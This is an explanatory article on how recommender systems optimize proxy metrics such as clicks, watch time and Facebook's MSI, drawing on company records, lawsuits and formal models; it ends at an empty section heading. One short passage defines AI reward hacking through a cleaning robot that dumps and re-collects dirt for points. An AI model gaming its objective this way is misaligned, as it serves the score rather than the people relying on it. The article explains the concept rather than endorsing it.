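# Goodharting in recommender systems: clicks, watch time and engagement as proxy metrics

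## How recommenders come to optimize proxies

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a Facebook feed or the products an online shop suggests. The ranker, the part that orders the items, sorts them by a number. Most large platforms get that number from engagement, meaning recorded user behavior such as clicks, minutes watched, likes, comments and shares. Designers usually say they want something else, such as users who are satisfied or well informed. Nobody can observe satisfaction for every user and every post, so platforms use engagement as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

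Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Goodharting means optimizing a proxy metric so hard that it stops tracking the goal, or that results on the goal get worse. Before that point, a proxy can be useful. Clicks carry some information about interest, for example, and a ranker that relies on them lightly may serve people well.

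### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is a convenient example. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) described a pipeline that starts by gathering candidate posts. Some are recent ones from accounts the user follows. To select others from the rest of the platform, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and a search finds the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

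Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, takes in the user's past engagement and estimates how likely this user is to perform each of fifteen actions on each candidate. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and dwelling (pausing on the post while scrolling). It also includes some unfriendly actions, such as tapping "not interested", blocking the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

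score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The weights are positive for friendly actions and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. The recommender then makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the screen.

People choose the weights applied to the model's predicted probabilities, and that choice contains much of the judgment about what makes a good post. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the weights in X's code in August 2026. Copying a post's link counted for about 20 points, a reply for about 5, following the author for about 4, a repost for about 1 and a like for 0.5. A 1% chance that the user copies the link thus adds about as much to the score as a 40% chance of a like. In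 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. One reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes in 2023, but only about 10 in August 2026. It's unlikely that the value of a reply to readers fell fivefold in those three years.

X is unusual in publishing its formula, but using a similar one is much more common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pools the experience of academics and of staff from seven large platforms. It describes the core of a ranker as typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. Some of those terms score an item's quality, such as whether it is spam or toxic. Ordering items by a user's predicted engagement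 is usually called "engagement-based ranking", so the name is a slight simplification for most real feeds.

A/B tests then decide which version ships. The company gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one, and compares. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as the objective, which is useful because "the platform maximizes engagement" could refer to any of them:

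- Company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users.
- Team goals over six to twelve months, which teams check against a holdout group that never received the new features.
- Launch criteria, usually changes in clicks, views or quality over a test of one or two weeks.
- The predicted probabilities inside the scoring formula.

A company can sincerely pursue retention (whether people keep coming back), the goal at the top of this list, and still release whichever changes raised clicks over two weeks.

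The tests do give companies a reason to rank by engagement. Several platforms had kept some users for months or years on a mostly reverse-chronological feed, which shows recent posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. In a 2018 Facebook experiment of this type, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. An ordinary launch test lasts about ten days, so it can miss much of an effect even on the metric it measures.

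### Why behavior became the target

Every session gives a platform behavioral data within seconds about everything on the screen, including posts the user scrolls past. Data on satisfaction is scarce, because a survey reaches only a small fraction of users and of the items they see. Five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues drew on already used surveys about single items ("Is this post worth your time?"), and several had trained models on the answers to predict the rest. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means that the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers. Surveys also need careful wording, because it's hard to get people to answer anything except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Satisfaction with the platform as a whole rarely changes by enough for a normal experiment to detect. A team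 that has to decide next week whether to launch will therefore rely on clicks or minutes.

There is also a principled case for optimizing behavior. Revealed preferences are inferred from what people do, while stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe engagement-based ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, since it treats engaging with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. To measure stated preferences, they asked Twitter users, tweet by tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like that one. Someone who trusts behavior can reply that saying you want something takes little effort, and that when a person asks for documentaries but watches football, the watching is evidence of what they want.

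Ranking by behavior works only if people act on wishes they would stand by, and some of the signals are barely voluntary. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out pauses while scrolling, arguing that ranking by such involuntary acts amplifies trashy material that people stare at but would never share. X's 2026 list of predicted actions, however, includes dwelling on a post.

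Deliberate signals can also be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys: the like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. A small share of users also produces most of the engagement, so the counts overrepresent them. User behavior also depends on earlier rankings. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that the rate of likes and reposts depended strongly on how high a post appeared. Good rankers place better matches higher, which may explain part of this difference, but a model trained on raw likes will still partly learn from old placements.

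Platforms have started to collect more stated preferences. In June 2026, Instagram extended to its main feed a feature that lets users choose the topics they're interested in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The usual obstacle is that few people use such controls. On most of the platforms in the workshop, at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button.

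### Three invented videos

Suppose a ranker has to order three videos. The numbers are made up.

| Video | Share of viewers who click | Average viewing after a click | Expected viewing per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| B | 8% | 300 seconds | 24 seconds |
| C | 10% | 1,200 seconds | 120 seconds |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Video A has a lurid title and little substance, so people click and leave. Video B is a short explanation that its viewers are glad to have watched. People watch Video C for twenty minutes and regret it afterwards.

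A ranker that sorts by clicks puts A first. One that sorts by watch time puts C first and A last, so switching metrics keeps the lurid title from ranking first. The regret is in neither column, so it doesn't affect either ranking.

Combining the two metrics, as real scoring formulas do, doesn't help here. C beats B on both clicks and seconds, so C outscores B whatever positive weights the company picks. The weights only determine whether A or C ranks first. Per showing, A earns 0.10 more clicks and 116 fewer seconds than C, so A wins if one click counts for more than 1,160 seconds of viewing, and otherwise C wins. B can rank first only if the score also accounts for viewers' regret, for instance by including a prediction of how they would answer a survey the next day.

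In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) discuss the same sequence in real systems. They count clickbait among the earliest recognized examples of recommender misalignment and describe time spent on a page as a substitute that is harder to game. But they warn that moving from clicks to time in the app could reduce clickbait and increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. One remedy they mention, which some in the industry call the regret test, is to show people a summary of their past month's use, give them time to reflect, and ask how happy they are with it.

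The available correlations give mixed evidence on how often real watch time goes wrong as it does for video C. Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, analyzed 1,125 random videos and, separately, 1,814 viewings by 158 people whose browsers logged what they watched. In both sets, people watched a larger share of a video when it had more likes per view. They also watched a larger share when it had more negative comments. The association with likes was stronger, which is somewhat reassuring for ranking by watch time. The negative comments are harder to interpret, since a sad or infuriating subject could produce them without anyone regretting the video, and the study can't establish causation.

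AI researchers use a related term, reward hacking, for when an AI system scores well on its specified objective but fails the purpose behind it. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each load of dirt might dump its bin on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Goodharting is the broader term, since a school or a central bank can do it without any AI.

### The model, the company and the creators

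When people blame "the algorithm" for video C, they run together three optimizers that push on the metric in different ways.

Training makes the model better at predicting the user behavior that the metric measures, and the sorting step ranks items by those predictions. The model can learn that lurid titles work without anyone programming that in. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranker, so the transformer has to learn from engagement histories what makes people click. This also makes the ranker hard to inspect. A researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* judged the code less transparent than it first appears, because a learned model now makes the selection and the code alone doesn't reveal what that model favors. Better prediction doesn't fix a bad metric, since a more accurate model of watch time would put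 video C first more reliably.

The company picks the metric and decides how long to keep it. YouTube turned from clicks toward watch time in 2012, and in 2018 Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar acts. X makes such changes more often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the public code as an outside observer, puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. In October X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

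Even a company that knows what it wants has trouble choosing weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the weights that maximize long-term retention would take many large, long experiments, so companies can explore only a small subset of the possible settings. Existing usage data gives more precise estimates, but hidden differences between users bias them, and there is no consensus on the best method. Retention is also a proxy if the company wants people to be glad they used the product.

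Creators adapt their content to whatever the ranker rewards. Under a watch-time ranker, for example, the maker of video A has good reason to start making videos like video C. The week after X released details of its ranking weights, Hutchinson published an article about them that gave advice on how to post. Some creators adapt without a published formula. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. Cunningham and colleagues report that the main tactic of these operators was to repost copied content that had high engagement rates. Such tactics change the pool of items the ranker chooses from, so a signal that tracked quality among posts people wrote for their own reasons may not track it among posts designed to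 trigger the signal.

Companies respond to this. According to Mick, X has added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says that predicted replies no longer count toward the ranking of a post with the reply label. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

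## What company records show: YouTube, clickbait and Facebook

### YouTube's switch to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos that got views. A view began with a click, so creators benefited from an eye-catching thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 post for creators, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as the example. Viewers who felt misled abandoned the video and clicked on another. If every click counts as a view, someone who abandons five disappointing videos adds five times as many views as someone who happily watches one to the end.

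The new target was the time a viewer would then spend on YouTube, including the suggested video and whatever they watched after it. YouTube summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching". Total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising as the company adjusted the suggestions further, and the average view got longer, though the post gave no figures. YouTube also judged the change by the quantity the ranker now maximized, so the rise shows that the engineering worked, but not whether viewers preferred the result.

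YouTube wrote that when people watch more, it signals that "they're happier with the content they've found". The company also gave other reasons to welcome more viewing. The average household watched several hours of television a day, YouTube had "a lot of growing to do" by comparison, and longer viewing meant more revenue for its partners.

Data from Park and colleagues weakly support the inference about happiness. Among their random videos, people watched about 9 percentage points more of a video for each one-standard-deviation rise in likes per view, but only about 2 points more for the same rise in negative comments. But the study measured how much of a single video people watched, while YouTube was maximizing the length of whole sessions. A session could be long because every video was good, or just because the next one was always easy to start.

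Creators responded to the new target at once. Some shortened their videos to raise retention, the share of a video that the average viewer watches, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't help, because the ranker considered what a video contributed to the whole session. The first group was right about retention. In the data from Park and colleagues, a video's length was the best predictor of the share watched, and people watched a larger share of shorter videos. But YouTube wasn't ranking by retention. It was more hedged about longer videos, saying that they don't "necessarily" lead to more watch time because it is harder to hold an audience for longer. This implies that padding a video does increase watch time if the audience stays. The same post advised creators to avoid "questionable optimization strategies" and promised them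 more detailed watch-time statistics within weeks.

Facebook made a similar change. Park and colleagues cite its 2014 announcement that it would use the time people spent on outside links to combat clickbait, meaning stories whose headlines attract many clicks but which few people read in depth. A reader who returns to the feed after three seconds probably didn't find what the headline promised. Both companies were now measuring what happened after the click, which helps detect content that disappoints people within seconds but not articles or videos that they finish and later wish they had skipped.

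### The search for "quality watch time"

YouTube itself stopped treating watch time as a sufficient measure of viewer satisfaction. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction" (*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, 2019). It gauged satisfaction from several signals, including viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

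People familiar with YouTube's plans described two further metrics from the next few years. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and posting comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. As of April 2019, the company hadn't settled how to define it. The definition mattered beyond recommendations because YouTube used its internal metrics as goals for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay. The company declined to comment on the new metrics or to say whether it had abandoned watch time.

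Surveys and likes are also imperfect measures of quality, because the people who respond are those who chose to watch. Fans of Logan Paul, a YouTube star whose videos advertisers and critics found troubling, typically clicked "like" and gave glowing survey responses. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Such a channel would get a high satisfaction score, which might accurately reflect its audience's views. But the score would leave out advertisers and the wider public, who also had a stake and aren't surveyed after each video.

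Viewers can also distort a score deliberately. In December 2018, many viewers clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own year-in-review video to protest its policies toward creators. In January 2019, YouTube said it was hiring people to review videos and would train its software on their judgments, following guidelines Google's search business already used. The reviewers add a judgment from outside the audience, but someone at YouTube has to decide what quality means.

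### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, reached almost the opposite conclusion to YouTube's in 2012. He cited research that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He therefore changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable.

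Staff also feared that users might eventually leave Facebook altogether, which Zuckerberg's announcement did not mention. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, draws on internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Facebook's teams "never really figured out why", as one data scientist later put it, though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. The fear of losing users is compatible with the motive Zuckerberg gave. An employee said in a training video that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

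The new metric was meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Facebook built the first version in little more than a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write in response. The metric's weights therefore combined estimates of which feedback people valued and which would get them to post again.

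A like earned one point. A reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, but the Journal reports 5 or 30.

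Here is how two invented posts would score before any multiplier:

| | Post 1: holiday photo | Post 2: political jibe |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 200 → 200 | 40 → 40 |
| Reactions (5 points) | 0 → 0 | 20 → 100 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 2 → 60 | 15 → 450 |
| Total | 260 | 590 |

The photo drew 202 responses and the jibe 75, yet the jibe scores more than twice as high. Without the significant comments, the photo would lead by 200 points to 140. A comment needed only five different "tokens", which are roughly words, to count as significant. "You are a complete idiot" therefore qualifies and adds as many points as 30 likes.

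The multipliers could have reversed this result. If all the responses to the jibe came from strangers, its score would drop to 177, below the photo's 260 (assuming that responses from friends count in full). If they all came from fellow group members, it would score 295, still above the photo. But when someone reshares a public post and their friends argue underneath, the argument presumably counts as interaction between friends.

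The surveys had also given Facebook a reason to give reshares less weight. Many respondents put a low value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw the resulting interaction as one between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still scored a reshare with a few words attached as highly as a thoughtful comment.

### What happened to feeds, publishers and parties

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that time on the platform had fallen, as predicted, while comments were declining more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But Metz cites a 2019 research note in which staff reported that time spent looking at the News Feed had risen. Both could be true, since people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed, but the difference makes it risky to treat Zuckerberg's "sacrifice" of users'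 time as evidence of the company's motives.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had decreased. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the weight given to comments and reshares more than offset that benefit.

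That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had collected 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

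In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and an inflammatory headline could produce both the clicks and the anger even if the ranking algorithm had no effect. Either way, a publisher choosing what to write would learn that posts that anger readers get more clicks. The researcher concluded that Facebook's financial incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

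Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. The Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. But the accounts are somewhat more credible because parties in several countries volunteered them even though they were unflattering.

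Facebook had introduced MSI partly to keep people coming back, but the metric also became less effective for that purpose. By April 2018 the company had found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mix of MSI and recommended video. Metz reports that in early 2019, about a year after the metric was introduced, the ranking team decided that optimizing for it was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

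### The fixes and what limited them

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He wrote that harmful posts could go viral this way before the company could catch them. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". The formula already used predictions about the user looking at a post, and this part added a prediction of the comments and shares the post would get along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because of how people further down the chain would probably react to it.

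In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it. She reported that he was open to testing, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

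That condition is hard to meet because the fix gives less distribution to posts that set off chains of comments and reshares, and MSI counts those comments and reshares. Some loss of MSI is close to unavoidable even if every user ends up better off. Zuckerberg was judging the fix by the metric it was meant to correct. In August 2021, however, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

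Staff also eventually reduced the weight of angry reactions. In December 2019 an angry reaction still counted the same as any other. By September 2020 Facebook had cut it to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero around October 1. A planning document from July shows that staff had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be more "externally defendable".

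The cut makes less difference than one might expect. If all 20 reactions to the political jibe above were angry, and nothing else in the formula changed, its score would fall from 590 to 520 at 1.5 points each and to 490 at zero. It would still easily outscore the holiday photo, because 450 of its points come from comments, which can also be angry. The October plan did exclude deleted and single-character comments from the count. *Filtering Out Engagement-Bait, Bullying, and Excessive Comments*, an internal note listed in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, sets out a plan for going further. That plan addresses the problem more directly, but it requires a reliable way to detect bullying, which is much harder than counting words.

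### Facebook's reply and a study of local parties

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. In a fuller statement to Fox Business, reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family to be better for well-being than the alternative. Backstrom was more direct, saying that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that Facebook had a team whose job was to limit the damage.

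The statement about divisions is surely right, but Facebook's researchers hadn't claimed otherwise. They had written that the new weights changed what publishers and parties chose to post, which would still be true even if American polarization had been rising since the 1970s.

An outside study from 2022 looked for a different political effect of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Kevin Reuning and co-authors compared engagement with the pages of local Republican and Democratic parties from January 2016 to August 2021, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. By the fall of 2018, engagement with the Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter. The researchers thought the ranking change might have doubled total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democratic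 parties posted more often.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, called this "implausible". It said that MSI had reduced the amount of public content in feeds, including posts by parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The comparison with Twitter partly answers the point about the election, since the same election took place there, though the two sites have different users. The timing is a bigger problem, because Facebook announced the change in January and the rise came months later. Reuning said that without access to the algorithm, the researchers couldn't tell what had caused it. The result also shows only who gained shares, not whether anyone's posts became angrier.

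### The 2026 court cases

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

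The verdict concerns addictive design as a whole, not a specific ranking metric. According to Scientific American, the negligence lay in features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in the failure to warn users about the risks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post, which encouraged the plaintiff's lawyers to focus on design features rather than the content that a ranker selects.

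Meta has since settled most of the cases that were close to going before a jury. In August it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to resolve claims by 52 attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The terms bar teenagers from Facebook and Instagram late at night and, by default, hide the number of likes and views on posts, though parents can override these settings, according to Daily Journal. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in the fall. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs by October 30. Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so there was no second verdict.

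The largest penalty has little to do with ranking. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, in a case that followed the Cambridge Analytica data scandal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta said it would appeal.

### How far to trust the leaked files

Internal files are good evidence of what staff knew, what they measured and what executives chose. Stepanov wrote down Zuckerberg's condition for colleagues who had to act on it, and she had no obvious reason to get it wrong. But the files are a selection from a much larger body of company records. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took them, her lawyers gave Congress redacted versions, and news organizations chose what to report. Gizmodo, which published many of the documents, left out two parts of a series explaining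 MSI because they contained sensitive information.

A single memo may also reflect only its writer's views. In a May 2018 slideshow called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off, but argued that ranking devalues friendship. A good ranker hides posts from friends you have little in common with, so adding more of them has no downside. Cameron and colleagues report that coworkers disagreed in the comments. Peretti ran a company that depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. His complaint is credible mainly because Facebook's data scientists found similar patterns in their own data.

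MSI's effect is harder to estimate cleanly, and Facebook's internal experiments may not isolate it either. An A/B test splits users between the old and new rankings, but the Polish party writes the same posts for everybody. If the party turns negative because most of its audience has the new ranking, users on the old ranking see the angrier posts too, and comparing the two groups will understate the effect.

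## What formal models show, and whether this is reward hacking

Companies record what users did and sometimes how they answered a survey, but not how well off a feed left them. In a formal model, the modeler specifies both the behavior and the welfare of users, so the two can be compared exactly. The results hold only for people who resemble the modeled users.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat a person scrolling through a feed as two decision makers. An impulsive self reacts to each item. A reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive self isn't hooked. The model counts only the reflective self's judgment as the user's welfare. It has four quantities:

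- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering leaving. The paper calls this "moreishness", as with potato chips.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.

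While the interest lasts, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1−q) items. Once it runs out, the user leaves immediately if the last item didn't hook the impulsive self. Otherwise they keep scrolling, getting nothing from the content and losing W per item, until an item fails to hook them. This overrun averages p/(1−p) items. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

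expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self anticipates the overrun and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, making the content more compulsive has these effects:

| p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users quitting "cold turkey". Engagement is highest at the setting where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

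Suppose instead that the platform leaves p at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 8/9. Sessions again grow from five items to nine, but utility rises from 5 to 9. An A/B test that measured session length would show the same gain for this change as for the move to p = 0.8, although utility per session is nine times as high after this change.

This problem arises even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, because the platform observes session length and not utility. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from behavior.

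More compulsive content can also make users better off, up to a point. If catchier items are more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, utility starts at 5, rises to 6 at p = 0.5 and falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8. It reaches zero just below p = 0.9, when sessions average about 13.6 items. A company that surveyed its users early on would correctly find that those with longer sessions were happier. If it kept pushing for longer sessions because of this, it would eventually reduce the utility of each visit to zero.

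Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. If maximizing engagement conflicts with maximizing user value, the content that maximizes engagement must either be more moreish than the content that is best for users, or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case doesn't require an impulsive self. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

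The model assumes that items are independent draws from an unchanging mix and that users don't form habits. It also assumes that people correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them, which is why utility never falls below zero. Someone who underestimates the overrun would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, so the model may overstate users' utility.

### Other ways to learn what users value

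Since session length is ambiguous, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at other data. A platform can ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. It can suggest breaks and see how many people leave then. It can also count visitors, because if people differ in what else they could be doing, rising moreishness drives some of them away even as sessions lengthen for those who remain.

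In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on the idea that whether users return is a better sign of value than how long they stay. In their model, each session raises the rate at which the user comes back. The part of this effect that comes from momentary gratification fades quickly, while the part that comes from real usefulness lasts. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, within the model, a platform with enough data on when people return can separate the two and rank by usefulness. They also test the method on synthetic data. The method depends on the assumption that the effect of gratification fades, so it would count a habit that brings someone back every morning for years as lasting value.

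Engagement can also mislead a platform that has no compulsive content. Suppose it shows two items at a time, and most users prefer popular material while a few would get far more out of a niche. Showing everyone popular items keeps engagement high, but the platform never learns which users would prefer the niche. A heuristic called PEAR first pairs popular items with niche ones, then adapts to what each user picks. If the platform is patient enough, PEAR achieves close to the highest possible engagement and utility at once, because the popular item keeps most users engaged during the experiment. This result assumes that users choose whichever item is best for them, which does not hold in the two-selves model. The simplest version also assumes that the platform knows in advance how common the niche taste is.

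### How hard a good proxy can be pushed

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask more generally how selective you can be before a measure that correlates well with a goal stops helping. They model the measure as the goal plus an error, and study the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring options. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are much more common than huge values of the goal, the top scores are mostly error and the correlation among them can turn negative. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless and a strong one when it does harm. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the measure remains excellent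 however hard you optimize it.

In the bad case, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1%, as a feed does when it picks 20 posts from 2,000 candidates, requires a correlation of about 0.99995. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't measure whether the errors of real feeds fit this case.

The simulation has one user and a recommender whose items are numbers. The user's original preference is 0.2, but their taste drifts toward the items they have already seen. At each of 100 steps, the user says whether they want a higher or lower number, and the recommender adjusts by an amount that depends on one setting. The developers' measure underestimates the drift because it gives the original preference as much weight as 50 past items, when the true figure is 5.

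El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random settings, across which the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the true goal. The highest goal value in any draw was 56,539, so choosing by the measure lost more than 98% of the best available value.

This loss is so large mainly because of the scoring rule. A recommendation that misses the user's taste by 0.1 earns about 100 points in a round, one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,000, and a perfect match earns 100,000. A few near-exact matches therefore make up most of the total, and a small mistake about the user is enough to lose them. Satisfaction with a real feed is presumably less sensitive to small errors, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice. It does show how a test on fixed data can miss a failure that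 arises because the recommender changes its users. Most of their theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful when the recommender changes its users in this way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes Goodhart's law without that assumption.

Results were less uniform in Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), a toy simulation of a society whose members either cooperate with their neighbors or exploit them. Someone connected to an exploiter can ask the recommender for a new contact. Engagement is the number of these requests, and the social good is the final share of cooperators. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement left few cooperators in networks of 10, 100 and 500 people, but in networks of 30 the best one left about half the population cooperating. Part of the conflict between engagement and cooperation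 is built into the model, because people with good neighbors never ask for new ones. Users in these runs also couldn't leave a bad recommender. When Carvalho let them switch between a rule that recommended cooperators and one standing in for an engagement maximizer, the first grew from 10% of users to more than half.

### Misspecified, hackable or hacked

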